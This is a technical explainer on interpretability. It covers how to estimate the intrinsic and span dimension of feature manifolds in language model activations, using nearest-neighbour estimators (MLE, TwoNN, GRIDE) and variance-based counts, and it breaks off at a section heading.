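# Estimating the intrinsic dimension of feature manifolds inside language model activations

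## Features, manifolds and what "dimension" means

The intrinsic dimension of a shape is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one because an angle is enough to locate any point on it, even though the circle lies in a two-dimensional plane. Statisticians have estimated intrinsic dimension from samples since at least the early 1970s. Interpretability researchers, who try to determine what a neural network computes from the numbers inside it, now estimate it for the shapes in which language models appear to store concepts.

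A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, an activation has 4,096 coordinates. One activation represents many variables at once, such as what the word means, which language the text is in, and whether the sentence is a question. Such a variable is a feature if the model represents it in some activations but not in most.

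For years, researchers assumed that a feature takes one direction in activation space and that its strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, with examples including a circle for the days of the week. They define a feature as a function from part of the input space to a vector of *d* numbers, active on that part and absent elsewhere. When *d* is above 1, they also require that no rotation or shift can split the feature into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Otherwise, any two unrelated variables could be combined and called a two-dimensional feature. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and a set of dog breeds might fail because a dog has only one breed. A circle passes because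 knowing one coordinate of a point on it always narrows down the other.

The feature manifold is the set of points that a feature's contribution can take in activation space. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue, and the evidence does not fully support using the word here. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call its use "partly convention" and "partly hope" in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*.

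### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A space with 4,096 coordinates has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models seem to store many more features than that. Storing more features than there are coordinates is called superposition. It is possible because many directions are nearly perpendicular, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 between them. Superposition causes interference, since reading one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. The interference stays small only while few features are active together.

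To pull such activations apart, researchers train a dictionary, a set of units whose sparse sums reconstruct activations. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), in which every unit is a single direction. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write its two steps as

$$\hat{f} = \sigma(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d \hat{f} + b_d .$$

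The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, commonly the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. The result $\hat{f}$ has one entry per unit. The decoder then adds up the columns of $W_d$, each weighted by its unit's entry, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\hat{f}),$$

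where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and $S$ is a sparsity penalty, either the number of non-zero entries in $\hat{f}$ or the sum of their sizes. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much error the SAE may accept in exchange for switching on fewer units. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more units than coordinates could reconstruct the same activation in countless ways, and nothing would favour the readable ones. SAEs now run to millions of units.

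A ReLU unit's output is never negative, so the unit can add its direction vector but not subtract it. A feature that extends both ways along a straight line through the origin therefore needs two units, and a feature that fills a plane needs at least three.

### The additive model

Bhalla and colleagues propose a description of activations that covers straight and curved features alike. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a study of vision models, add a noise term to it:

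$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i + \varepsilon, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i .$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_n$ are the feature manifolds, $S$ is the small set of features active on this input, $m_i$ is a point on the *i*-th manifold, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise. For the word "Tuesday" in a French recipe, the sum might include a point on the weekday circle, a step along a direction for French, and contributions from dozens of other features. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to the older picture of one direction per concept. Both papers use the formula as a hypothesis precise enough to test methods against, without asserting that real activations obey it.

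Under this model, reading an activation means finding which features are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Measuring a single feature's dimension is hard because an estimate from raw activations includes the coordinates of every active feature. For example, if two circular features are active together in separate planes and their angles vary independently, the activation moves over a two-dimensional surface, although each feature has dimension 1. With ten such features, it moves over a ten-dimensional one.

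In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out that every feature has a magnitude as well as a position, so a circle whose strength varies is a family of scaled circles shrinking towards the origin. Engels and colleagues likewise describe their weekday feature as closer to a cone. By convention, statements such as "a circle has dimension 1" leave out the magnitude. Where the magnitude varies, an estimator applied to the data should find one more dimension.

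### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its span dimension is the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains it. The two are equal for a straight line through the origin but differ for curved shapes.

| Shape | Points | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | $(t)$ | 1 | 1 |
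| Circle centred on the origin | $(\cos t, \sin t)$ | 1 | 2 |
| Surface of a sphere centred on the origin | all points at distance 1 in three dimensions | 2 | 3 |
| Helix | $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$ | 1 | 3 |

The helix $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$ has intrinsic dimension 1, because the single number $t$ specifies each point on it, but two linear directions are not enough to contain it. If a full turn lay in a plane through the origin, there would be constants $\alpha, \beta, \gamma$, not all zero, with $\alpha \cos t + \beta \sin t + \gamma t = 0$ for every $t$ from 0 to $2\pi$. Setting $t = 0$ gives $\alpha = 0$. Setting $t = \pi$ then gives $\gamma = 0$, and $t = \pi/2$ gives $\beta = 0$, which contradicts the assumption that the constants are not all zero.

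Span dimension depends on where the origin is. Lifting the circle to a height $h$ above its plane, so that its points are $(\cos t, \sin t, h)$, raises its span dimension to 3 but leaves its intrinsic dimension at 1. An SAE's decoder offset $b_d$ can absorb one such shift for the whole dictionary, but it cannot recentre every feature separately.

Terminology varies between papers. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses "embedding dimension" for the number of directions a shape needs. In its example, a circle in ordinary space has intrinsic dimension 1, embedding dimension 2 and ambient dimension 3. The paper also shows how a network layer can raise the embedding dimension, by re-expressing three points on a line in a new basis and applying ReLU. Setting the negative coordinates to zero bends the line, so the points then need two directions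 instead of one.

Language models supply real cases of the gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activation for a number $a$ as a linear map applied to the list

$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

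With one period $T_1$ this is an ordinary helix in three directions, and with $k$ periods it needs $2k+1$. Their full fit uses the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so it has nine directions for a curve along which a single number still fixes the position. (Strictly, whole numbers fill only eight of the nine, since $\sin \pi a$ is zero for every one of them. A sample can miss a direction that the curve has.)

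Gurnee and colleagues found a similar curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which tracks the number of characters since the last line break so that it can wrap text at the right width. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and looked for the directions along which these averages vary most. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three the points trace something like a helix. A linear readout of the count still reached an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a good linear fit is weak evidence that a feature is a straight line. They explain the twisting as a trade-off. A single direction would crowd neighbouring counts together and 150 perpendicular directions would be wasteful, but a curve that twists through a few directions keeps the counts distinguishable without using many dimensions. The figure of six depends on the 95% tolerance, as any span dimension measured on real data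 depends on the chosen accuracy, and the strict span dimension of the 150 averages may well be higher.

The definition of intrinsic dimension doesn't limit span dimension, because a curve can keep turning into new directions. Fel and colleagues therefore separately assume that each feature occupies a small linear subspace, which they note is a stronger condition than low intrinsic dimension. They have reason to expect trained networks to satisfy it, because features active at the same time can avoid interfering with each other only if their span dimensions add up to no more than the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates and a hundred active features, that leaves about 40 directions per feature. The total across all features, active or not, can far exceed the number of coordinates, and Bhalla and colleagues use this excess as their criterion for superposition.

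Most estimators of dimension target intrinsic dimension, including the three used most often in work on neural networks, TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE, which all infer it from ratios of distances between neighbouring points. But the number of directions a linear dictionary unit needs to represent a manifold is the manifold's span dimension. An analyst who correctly estimates a helix's intrinsic dimension as 1, and then gives it only one direction, flattens it onto a line. Papers don't always distinguish the two. Fel and colleagues refer to the "intrinsic dimensionality" of visual concepts but measure it by stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Stable rank is a soft count of linear directions, so it belongs with span dimension.

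### Pointwise dimension and the need for a scale

To estimate intrinsic dimension from data, one needs a definition that refers to how the data spread out. The mathematician Lai-Sang Young supplied one in 1982. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution of the points and $B(x, r)$ the ball of radius $r$ around a point $x$. The pointwise dimension at $x$, when the limit exists, is

$$d_\mu(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

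*Clustering by latent dimensions* (2018) gives the intuition that a small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ holds a probability of roughly $\rho r^d$ for some constant $\rho$. Doubling the radius multiplies the probability by $2^d$, which is 2 on a curve and 4 on a surface. If points are spread evenly on a circle of radius 1, a small ball covers an arc of length about $2r$ out of $2\pi$, so it holds a probability of about $r/\pi$. If they are spread evenly on a sphere of radius 1, it holds $r^2/4$.

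Because of the constant, the fraction in the definition converges slowly on the circle. It is 1.25 at $r = 0.01$ and still 1.08 at a radius of one millionth. Comparing two radii removes the constant. On the circle, the logarithm of the ratio of probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the ratio of radii, is almost exactly 1 for any two small radii. Ratio-based estimators use this, and Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE are all estimators of the pointwise dimension. The choice of definition hardly matters for smooth manifolds. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, find that the usual definitions, from covering dimension to correlation dimension, agree on them.

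Taken literally, though, the limit is zero for every finite data set. If each of $N$ distinct points has probability $1/N$, a ball around one of them contains only that point once its radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour. As the radius shrinks further, the numerator stays at $\log(1/N)$ while the denominator goes to minus infinity, so the fraction goes to zero. Schulte and Rügamer show that the same holds for the full set of activations a language model can produce, because its vocabulary is finite. Binnie and colleagues make the related point that a one-dimensional curve can always be drawn through a finite set of points, however scattered. They conclude that a data set has no intrinsic dimension of its own, and that only the shape behind the sampling process has one.

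A practical estimate therefore has to stop short of the limit, at some neighbourhood scale, meaning the distance or number of neighbours over which the estimator works. The result can depend heavily on that scale. For example, a very long helix with radius 1 and a gap of 0.1 between turns is a curve, so its intrinsic dimension is 1. A ball of radius 0.02 contains a piece of a single strand, and the amount of curve inside it grows in proportion to $r$, which gives dimension 1. A ball of radius 0.35 contains pieces of seven neighbouring turns. At that scale the helix is hard to tell from the surface of a tube, and the estimate approaches 2. A ball of radius 10 contains whole sections of the tube, which at that scale resembles a thick line, and the estimate falls back towards 1.

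Theory offers limited help in choosing the number of neighbours. Binnie and colleagues report that the guarantees for some estimators require this number to grow without bound while its share of the data shrinks to zero, which is impossible with a fixed sample. In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026), Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues used the 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference texts because smaller neighbourhoods gave unstable estimates. They warn that a stable estimate is not necessarily local, and they interpret their results relative to that scale. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) traces a transition between a local and a global regime in Qwen3-8B as the neighbourhood scale changes, in early, middle and late layers.

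### Block dictionaries

In a block dictionary, each unit is a small subspace, called a block, that switches on or off as a whole. An active block $g$ adds $z_g D_g$ to the reconstruction, where the rows of $D_g$ are the block's directions and the entries of $z_g$ are the coordinates along them. The block size is the number of rows in $D_g$.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the example of a circle of colours, which can occupy a single block if the block size is at least the circle's span dimension. The block size has to be chosen, and the right choice may differ from feature to feature. This raises the questions of how to measure the dimension of a feature that never appears alone, from a finite and noisy sample, and how a dictionary should use the result.

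## Estimating dimension from distances to nearest neighbours

MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE all build on the scaling rule behind pointwise dimension, that a small ball's share of the points grows as its radius to the power $d$. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, write the relation for a ball of radius $r$ that holds $k$ of the $n$ points as

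$$\frac{k}{n} \approx \rho\, \omega_d\, r^d .$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the points around the centre, and $\omega_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The density cancels when one divides the equations for two balls with the same centre:

$$\frac{k_2}{k_1} \approx \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^d, \qquad d \approx \frac{\log (k_2/k_1)}{\log (r_2/r_1)} .$$

Suppose the tenth-nearest neighbour of a point is at distance 1 and the twentieth is at distance 1.41. The number of neighbours doubles while the radius grows by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, so $d$ is about 2. If the twentieth neighbour were at 1.07, $d$ would be about 10. The MADA estimator does this calculation at every point and averages the results (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*). MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE add a probability model for the distances.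 The model determines how much weight each distance should get and how uncertain the result is.

### What the model assumes

The points must be independent draws from one distribution on the manifold. Activations at neighbouring tokens of one text share most of their context, so a sample meets this condition only if tokens from the same text are far apart. The density must be roughly constant across each point's neighbourhood, though it may differ between neighbourhoods. The manifold must also be nearly flat at that scale, so that the straight-line distance between two neighbours is close to the distance along the manifold.

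Under these conditions, the points around any centre approximately follow a Poisson process. The expected number of points in a region is proportional to its volume, and the counts in regions that don't overlap are independent.

### The maximum likelihood estimator

In 2004, Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, applied this model to a ball that grows outwards from a point $x$. New points enter the ball at a rate proportional to its surface area, which is $\lambda(t) = \theta\, \omega_d\, d\, t^{d-1}$ at radius $t$, where $\theta$ is the number of points per unit of volume. If $m$ points enter before the ball reaches radius $R$, at distances $r_1, \dots, r_m$, the log-likelihood is

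$$L(d, \theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \lambda(r_j) - \int_0^R \lambda(t)\, dt .$$

Maximising over $\theta$ gives $\theta\, \omega_d R^d = m$, so the fitted density reproduces the observed count. Substituting this back removes both $\theta$ and $\omega_d$. The terms that still depend on $d$ are $m \log d - d \sum_j \log (R/r_j)$, and setting their derivative to zero gives $1/d$ as the average of $\log(R/r_j)$. In practice one usually fixes the number of neighbours $k$ and takes $R$ to be the distance $r_k$ to the last of them:

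$$\hat d_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j<k} \bigl(\log r_k(x) - \log r_j(x)\bigr)} .$$

Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the $k$-th. The logarithms are then small, and their inverse is large.

The $k-1$ logarithms behave like independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. Their average is an unbiased estimate of $1/d$, but its inverse overestimates $d$ on average, by a factor of $(k-1)/(k-2)$. Levina and Bickel note that replacing $k-1$ with $k-2$ in the formula removes this bias and gives a variance of $d^2/(k-3)$. With 20 neighbours, the standard deviation of the estimate at a single point is about 24% of $d$.

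Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all points, and then over every number of neighbours $k$ from 10 to 20. On samples of 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, their estimates averaged 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The correlation dimension, an older method that counts pairs of points within a given distance, averaged 2.0 on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.24.

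David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani objected to the way Levina and Bickel average over points. If the points are treated as independent, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the likelihoods at each point. As Binnie and colleagues explain, the value of $d$ that maximises this product is the harmonic mean of the local estimates:

$$\hat d = \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\hat d_k(x_i)} \right]^{-1} .$$

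For example, local estimates of 2 and 6 have an ordinary mean of 4 and a harmonic mean of 3. The correction matters most when $k$ is small. Under the model, the ordinary mean of the uncorrected local estimates has an expected value 12.5% too high at $k = 10$, twice the true dimension at $k = 3$, and infinite at $k = 2$. The harmonic mean averages the logarithms, which are unbiased estimates of $1/d$, and takes the inverse once at the end. Both versions remain in use. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) ran MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE on 28 open models and list the two means as alternatives in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*.

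### TwoNN

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. This keeps the neighbourhood as small as possible, so density and curvature vary little within it.

The derivation compares two volumes. The ball that reaches the nearest neighbour has volume $\omega_d r_1^d$, and the shell between the two neighbours has volume $\omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$. Under the Poisson model, these volumes are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The probability that the shell is more than $t$ times as large as the ball is then $1/(1+t)$, whatever the density. If $\mu = r_2/r_1$, the shell is exactly $\mu^d - 1$ times as large as the ball, and therefore

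$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d} \quad \text{for } m \ge 1 .$$

This is a Pareto law with shape parameter $d$, which can also be derived more quickly. Given the position of the second neighbour, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre with probability $m^{-d}$, the smaller ball's share of the volume.

It follows that $\log \mu$ has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$, and the maximum likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

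$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i} .$$

This estimator equals the harmonic-mean version of the MLE at $k = 2$. Denti and colleagues put $N-1$ in the numerator to remove a small upward bias.

Suppose four points have the ratios 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.262, 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.456, so the estimated dimension is 4 divided by 1.456, or about 2.75. Replacing $N$ with $N-1$ in the numerator corrects the bias and lowers the estimate to 2.06, a considerable change that reflects how few points there are. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 6.0. The standard error is approximately $d/\sqrt N$, which is about 5% of $d$ for 400 points and 1% for 10,000.

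Facco and colleagues did not use this formula. Their method sorts the ratios, computes the fraction $F$ of ratios at or below each one, and uses the Pareto law in the form

$$-\log\bigl(1 - F(\mu)\bigr) = d \log \mu .$$

The left-hand side, plotted against $\log \mu$, should follow a straight line through the origin with slope $d$. In the four-point example, the largest ratio must be dropped because it has $F = 1$, which makes the left-hand side infinite. A line fitted to the other three has a slope of about 3.2, noticeably different from 2.75, but the two methods should nearly agree when there are thousands of points. A clear bend in the plot means that the model's assumptions have failed.

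The few largest ratios can change the slope of the fitted line, so Facco and colleagues discard the top 10%. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with very heavy tails, this raised their estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. On a Swiss roll, the estimate was 2.01 with or without trimming. Applying the formula $N / \sum \log \mu_i$ to the trimmed ratios, however, gives an estimate about a third too high, even when the data follow the Pareto law exactly.

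The formula also fails on points that are too regular to be random draws. For example, averaging a model's activations for each weekday gives seven points. If these are evenly spaced on a circle, each has two nearest neighbours at exactly the same distance, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension of the circle is infinite. The formula does not cap the estimate at the number of coordinates, and Binnie and colleagues note that estimators of this type can exceed that number. Duplicates cause the opposite error, because they make $r_1$ zero and the ratio infinite. A language model produces identical activations whenever the text up to a token is identical, so duplicates should be removed first.

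### Why high dimensions are hard to tell apart

Half of all TwoNN ratios lie above the value of $m$ for which $m^{-d} = 1/2$, so the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$.

| Intrinsic dimension | Median of $r_2/r_1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.007 |

The ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first differs clearly between a curve and a surface, but at dimension 100 the second neighbour is typically less than 1% further away than the first. The standard error of the estimate is $d/\sqrt N$, so reducing it to a quarter of a dimension takes about 16 points at $d = 1$, 1,600 at $d = 10$ and 160,000 at $d = 100$.

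Larger samples don't remove systematic errors in the distances, and these errors change the estimate more when $d$ is large. If an error adds 0.001 to every $\log \mu$, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.999, 10 becomes 9.9, and 100 becomes 91. Denti and colleagues advise treating high estimates as lower bounds, because for a fixed sample size, the density is less likely to be constant out to the second neighbour when the dimension is high.

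### GRIDE

A point's two nearest neighbours can be so close that their distances reflect noise more than the shape of the manifold. To avoid this, Denti and colleagues developed GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, which uses the ratio of distances $\mu = r_{n_2}/r_{n_1}$ for any two neighbour ranks $n_1 < n_2$.

The ratio is a product of steps from each neighbour to the next, $r_{n_1+1}/r_{n_1}$, then $r_{n_1+2}/r_{n_1+1}$, and so on up to $r_{n_2}/r_{n_2-1}$. Under the Poisson model the steps are independent, and the logarithm of the step from neighbour $l-1$ to neighbour $l$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/((l-1)d)$. Adding up the logarithms gives the density of the full ratio,

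$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(n_1,\, n_2 - n_1)}\; \mu^{-n_1 d - 1} \left(1 - \mu^{-d}\right)^{n_2 - n_1 - 1}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, a constant that makes the total probability 1. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 2$ this is the Pareto law of TwoNN.

The usual choice is $n_2 = 2n_1$. With $n_1 = n$, the maximum likelihood estimate solves

$$\frac{N}{d} + (n-1) \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_i^d \log \mu_i}{\mu_i^d - 1} - (2n-1) \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mu_i = 0 .$$

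For $n = 1$ the middle term disappears and the TwoNN formula remains. For larger $n$ there is no closed-form solution, but the likelihood has a single peak. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, finds this peak by repeatedly halving the interval from 0.001 to 1,000.

The typical ratio between the distances to the $n$-th and $2n$-th neighbours hardly changes as $n$ grows. It stays near $2^{1/d}$, the median ratio in TwoNN, because doubling the number of points in a ball multiplies its radius by about that factor. But the spread around this value becomes much smaller. The standard deviation of $\log \mu$ is as large as its mean in TwoNN, and only about a quarter of the mean with the 16th and 32nd neighbours.

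### Scale analysis and plateaus

An estimate from one pair of neighbours applies to one neighbourhood scale. A scale analysis repeats the estimate at many scales and plots the results. The reported dimension is the value on a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays nearly constant.

TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours, so the only way to enlarge its neighbourhoods is to use fewer data points. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat plane and added a little Gaussian noise in 20 other directions. When they split the data into samples of about 1,000 points, the estimate plateaued at 2. In larger samples, the distances between neighbours shrank to the size of the noise, and the estimate rose. In very small samples it fell towards 1, since two points always lie on a line.

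GRIDE keeps all the data and uses more distant neighbours, typically doubling the ranks from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, then 4 and 8, and so on. Doimo compared the two approaches on 20,000 points from a noisy spiral in the plane. The estimates were near 2 when neighbours were much closer than the noise level, and near 1 when they were more than ten times as far apart as the noise level. TwoNN still indicated dimension 2 at an average neighbour distance of four times the noise level, while GRIDE already indicated 1 at about three times. Distances to the two nearest neighbours vary a lot from point to point, so even a thinned sample contains some pairs close enough for noise to dominate, whereas distances to later neighbours vary less.

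Real data don't always produce a plateau. On 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, the estimates in Doimo's comparison of six methods rose from about 8 to 13 as the neighbourhoods shrank. A single estimate for such data depends on the scale the analyst chooses.

A plateau can also reflect variation that the analyst did not mean to measure. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* applies GRIDE to activations of nouns at six scales, from $n_2 = 16$ to $n_2 = 512$. If a data set has 400 activations for each noun, the 128 nearest neighbours of an activation can all belong to the same noun, but the 512 nearest must include others. The estimate at $n_2 = 128$ can therefore reflect how one noun varies with context, while the estimate at $n_2 = 512$ also reflects how nouns differ.

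In high dimensions, the distances to a point's nearest neighbours span a narrow range. The distance to the $k$-th neighbour grows roughly as $k^{1/d}$, so going from the 2nd neighbour to the 32nd multiplies the radius by 16 on a curve and by 4 on a surface, but only by 1.3 in ten dimensions. Doubling the radius in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many neighbours. A dimension estimate that looks stable across many values of $k$ may therefore cover almost no change in distance.

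Using the same pair of ranks for every point also makes neighbourhoods small where points are dense and large where they are sparse. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes a variant of GRIDE in which each point gets its own $n_2$. The aim is to make each neighbourhood large enough to avoid the effects of noise but small enough that the density within it is constant.

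### Choosing between the three estimators

The table compares them for $N$ points. The standard errors hold only if the model is correct and the ratios at different points are independent.

| | MLE (harmonic mean) | TwoNN | GRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances used at each point | All up to the $k$-th neighbour | First and second neighbour | Neighbours $n_1$ and $n_2$ |
| Standard error as a share of $d$ | $1/\sqrt{N(k-1)}$ | $1/\sqrt N$ | About $0.25/\sqrt N$ for ranks 16 and 32 |
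| Density must be constant out to | The $k$-th neighbour | The second neighbour | Neighbour $n_2$ |
| Calculation | Closed formula | Closed formula or line fit | Numerical search |
| Choices to make | $k$ and the kind of mean | Share of ratios to discard, sample sizes | $n_1$ and $n_2$ |

With $k = 32$, MLE has the smallest standard error of the three, about $0.18/\sqrt N$, because it uses the distances that GRIDE skips. In practice its advantage is smaller, because nearby points share many neighbours and their local estimates are therefore not independent. Denti and colleagues expect this to affect GRIDE less because it uses only two distances per point. TwoNN has the largest standard error, but with 10,000 points it is only 1% of $d$, and errors from noise or curvature will often be larger.

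A narrow confidence interval is weak evidence that an estimate is right. On points from a uniform two-dimensional distribution, Doimo obtained 1.930 ± 0.001 from GRIDE with $n_1 = 256$. The true dimension, 2, lies far outside this interval because the large neighbourhoods reached the edge of the data, which biased the estimate, and the interval measures only random error. Doimo recommends comparing the observed distribution of ratios with the predicted one before trusting the interval.

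Computing time is rarely a reason to choose one of the three methods over another. In Doimo's tests on 50,000 small images, each took about two minutes, compared with 19 minutes for DANCo, which also uses the angles between neighbours. Nearly all of the two minutes went into computing distances, and GRIDE's numerical search took 0.28 seconds. A complete scale analysis on the layers of an image classifier took about half as long with GRIDE as with TwoNN. For a large sample with an unknown noise level, a GRIDE scale analysis is a sensible default because it includes the TwoNN estimate at its smallest scale.

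### One global estimate or one per point

MLE produces an estimate at every point, which the analyst can keep or average. TwoNN and GRIDE, as usually applied, pool the ratios of all points into one global estimate. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux consider this distinction less fundamental than it seems, because anyone can average local estimates or apply a global method to part of the data. In practice, the methods differ in how much data each estimate uses. A single TwoNN ratio is almost useless because the upper end of its 95% interval for $d$ is nearly 150 times the lower end. MLE with 20 neighbours is far more precise, but at $d = 10$ its standard deviation at one point is still about 2.4. Using 100 neighbours reduces that to about 1, but the estimate then describes a larger region.

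Pooling makes sense if all the points come from manifolds of the same dimension. If half of them lie on a curve and half on a separate surface, the average of $\log \mu$ is 0.75 and TwoNN returns 1.33, which is the dimension of neither. A set of activations could well be such a mixture, since different features are active in different texts.

Denti (2021), in *intRinsic*, describes Hidalgo, a method that sorts the points into groups and estimates one dimension for each group. The ratios alone are not enough to sort the points, because the Pareto distributions for different dimensions overlap heavily. A ratio of 1.2, for example, is plausible both on a curve and in five dimensions. Hidalgo therefore also assumes that neighbouring points usually belong to the same manifold. Doimo suggests replacing Hidalgo's TwoNN ratios with GRIDE ratios from the fourth and eighth neighbours, because the distributions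 of the GRIDE ratios overlap less.

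## Estimating dimension from variance, angles and spanning trees

Distance-ratio estimators use only the distances from a point to its neighbours. Other estimators use the directions in which the points vary, the angles between neighbours, or the length of the shortest network that connects the whole sample. Some of these methods measure span dimension instead of intrinsic dimension, so two methods can give different correct answers for the same data.

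### Counting directions by variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$. If the points lie in a subspace with $s$ dimensions, at most $s$ of these variances are nonzero, so PCA on a whole data set estimates span dimension. But PCA normally subtracts the mean first, which can hide a dimension. A circle lifted to a fixed height above the origin has span dimension 3, but PCA finds only two directions with nonzero variance because the height never varies. PCA without subtracting the mean counts the third dimension too.

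In real data almost every variance is above zero, and the analyst needs a rule for which ones to count. A common rule takes the smallest number of components that together hold a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90% or 99%. Three other measures give a soft count, which need not be a whole number:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr).$$

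Here $\lambda_1$ is the largest variance and $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$. The sum inside the exponential is the entropy of these shares. If $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, all three measures equal $k$. They differ when the variances are unequal, for example 1, 0.5 and 0.05:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.55 / 1 | 1.55 |
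| Participation ratio | 1.55² / (1 + 0.25 + 0.0025) | 1.92 |
| Effective rank | exp(0.758) | 2.1 |
| Components for 90% of variance | The first two hold 96.8% | 2 |
| Components for 99% of variance | All three are needed | 3 |

Stable rank is never larger than the participation ratio, which is never larger than the effective rank, because the three give progressively more weight to weak directions. (Some papers compute the effective rank from singular values, the square roots of the variances, which gives 2.6 in this example.) The differences can be much larger in a space with thousands of coordinates. Adding 4,093 more directions with a variance of 0.001 each raises the stable rank to 5.6, the participation ratio to 25 and the effective rank to about 920. The 90% rule then returns more than 3,500 components. A reported "effective dimension" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

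Soft counts can also fall well below the true span dimension. One full turn of the helix $(\cos t, \sin t, t)$ spans three dimensions, but the variances along its principal directions are about 3.6, 0.5 and 0.18, so the participation ratio is 1.4 and the stable rank 1.2. A dictionary unit with a single direction would miss 16% of this helix's variance. A variance threshold set to the required accuracy is therefore a more direct way to choose a block size than a soft count.

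Small samples limit the dimension that any of these measures can detect. As Binnie and colleagues note, $N$ points always fit in a flat space of dimension $N-1$. For example, a model's average activations for the seven weekdays can't span more than six directions after centring, even if the feature itself uses more.

In *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets I*, Little, Maggioni and Rosasco (2012) describe Meyer's staircase, an extreme example of a curve that keeps turning into new directions. One can picture it as a short run of ones sliding along a long row of zeros. A single number, the position of the run, fixes the whole vector. But vectors whose runs don't overlap are perpendicular, so PCA finds as many directions as the space allows.

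### Local principal component analysis

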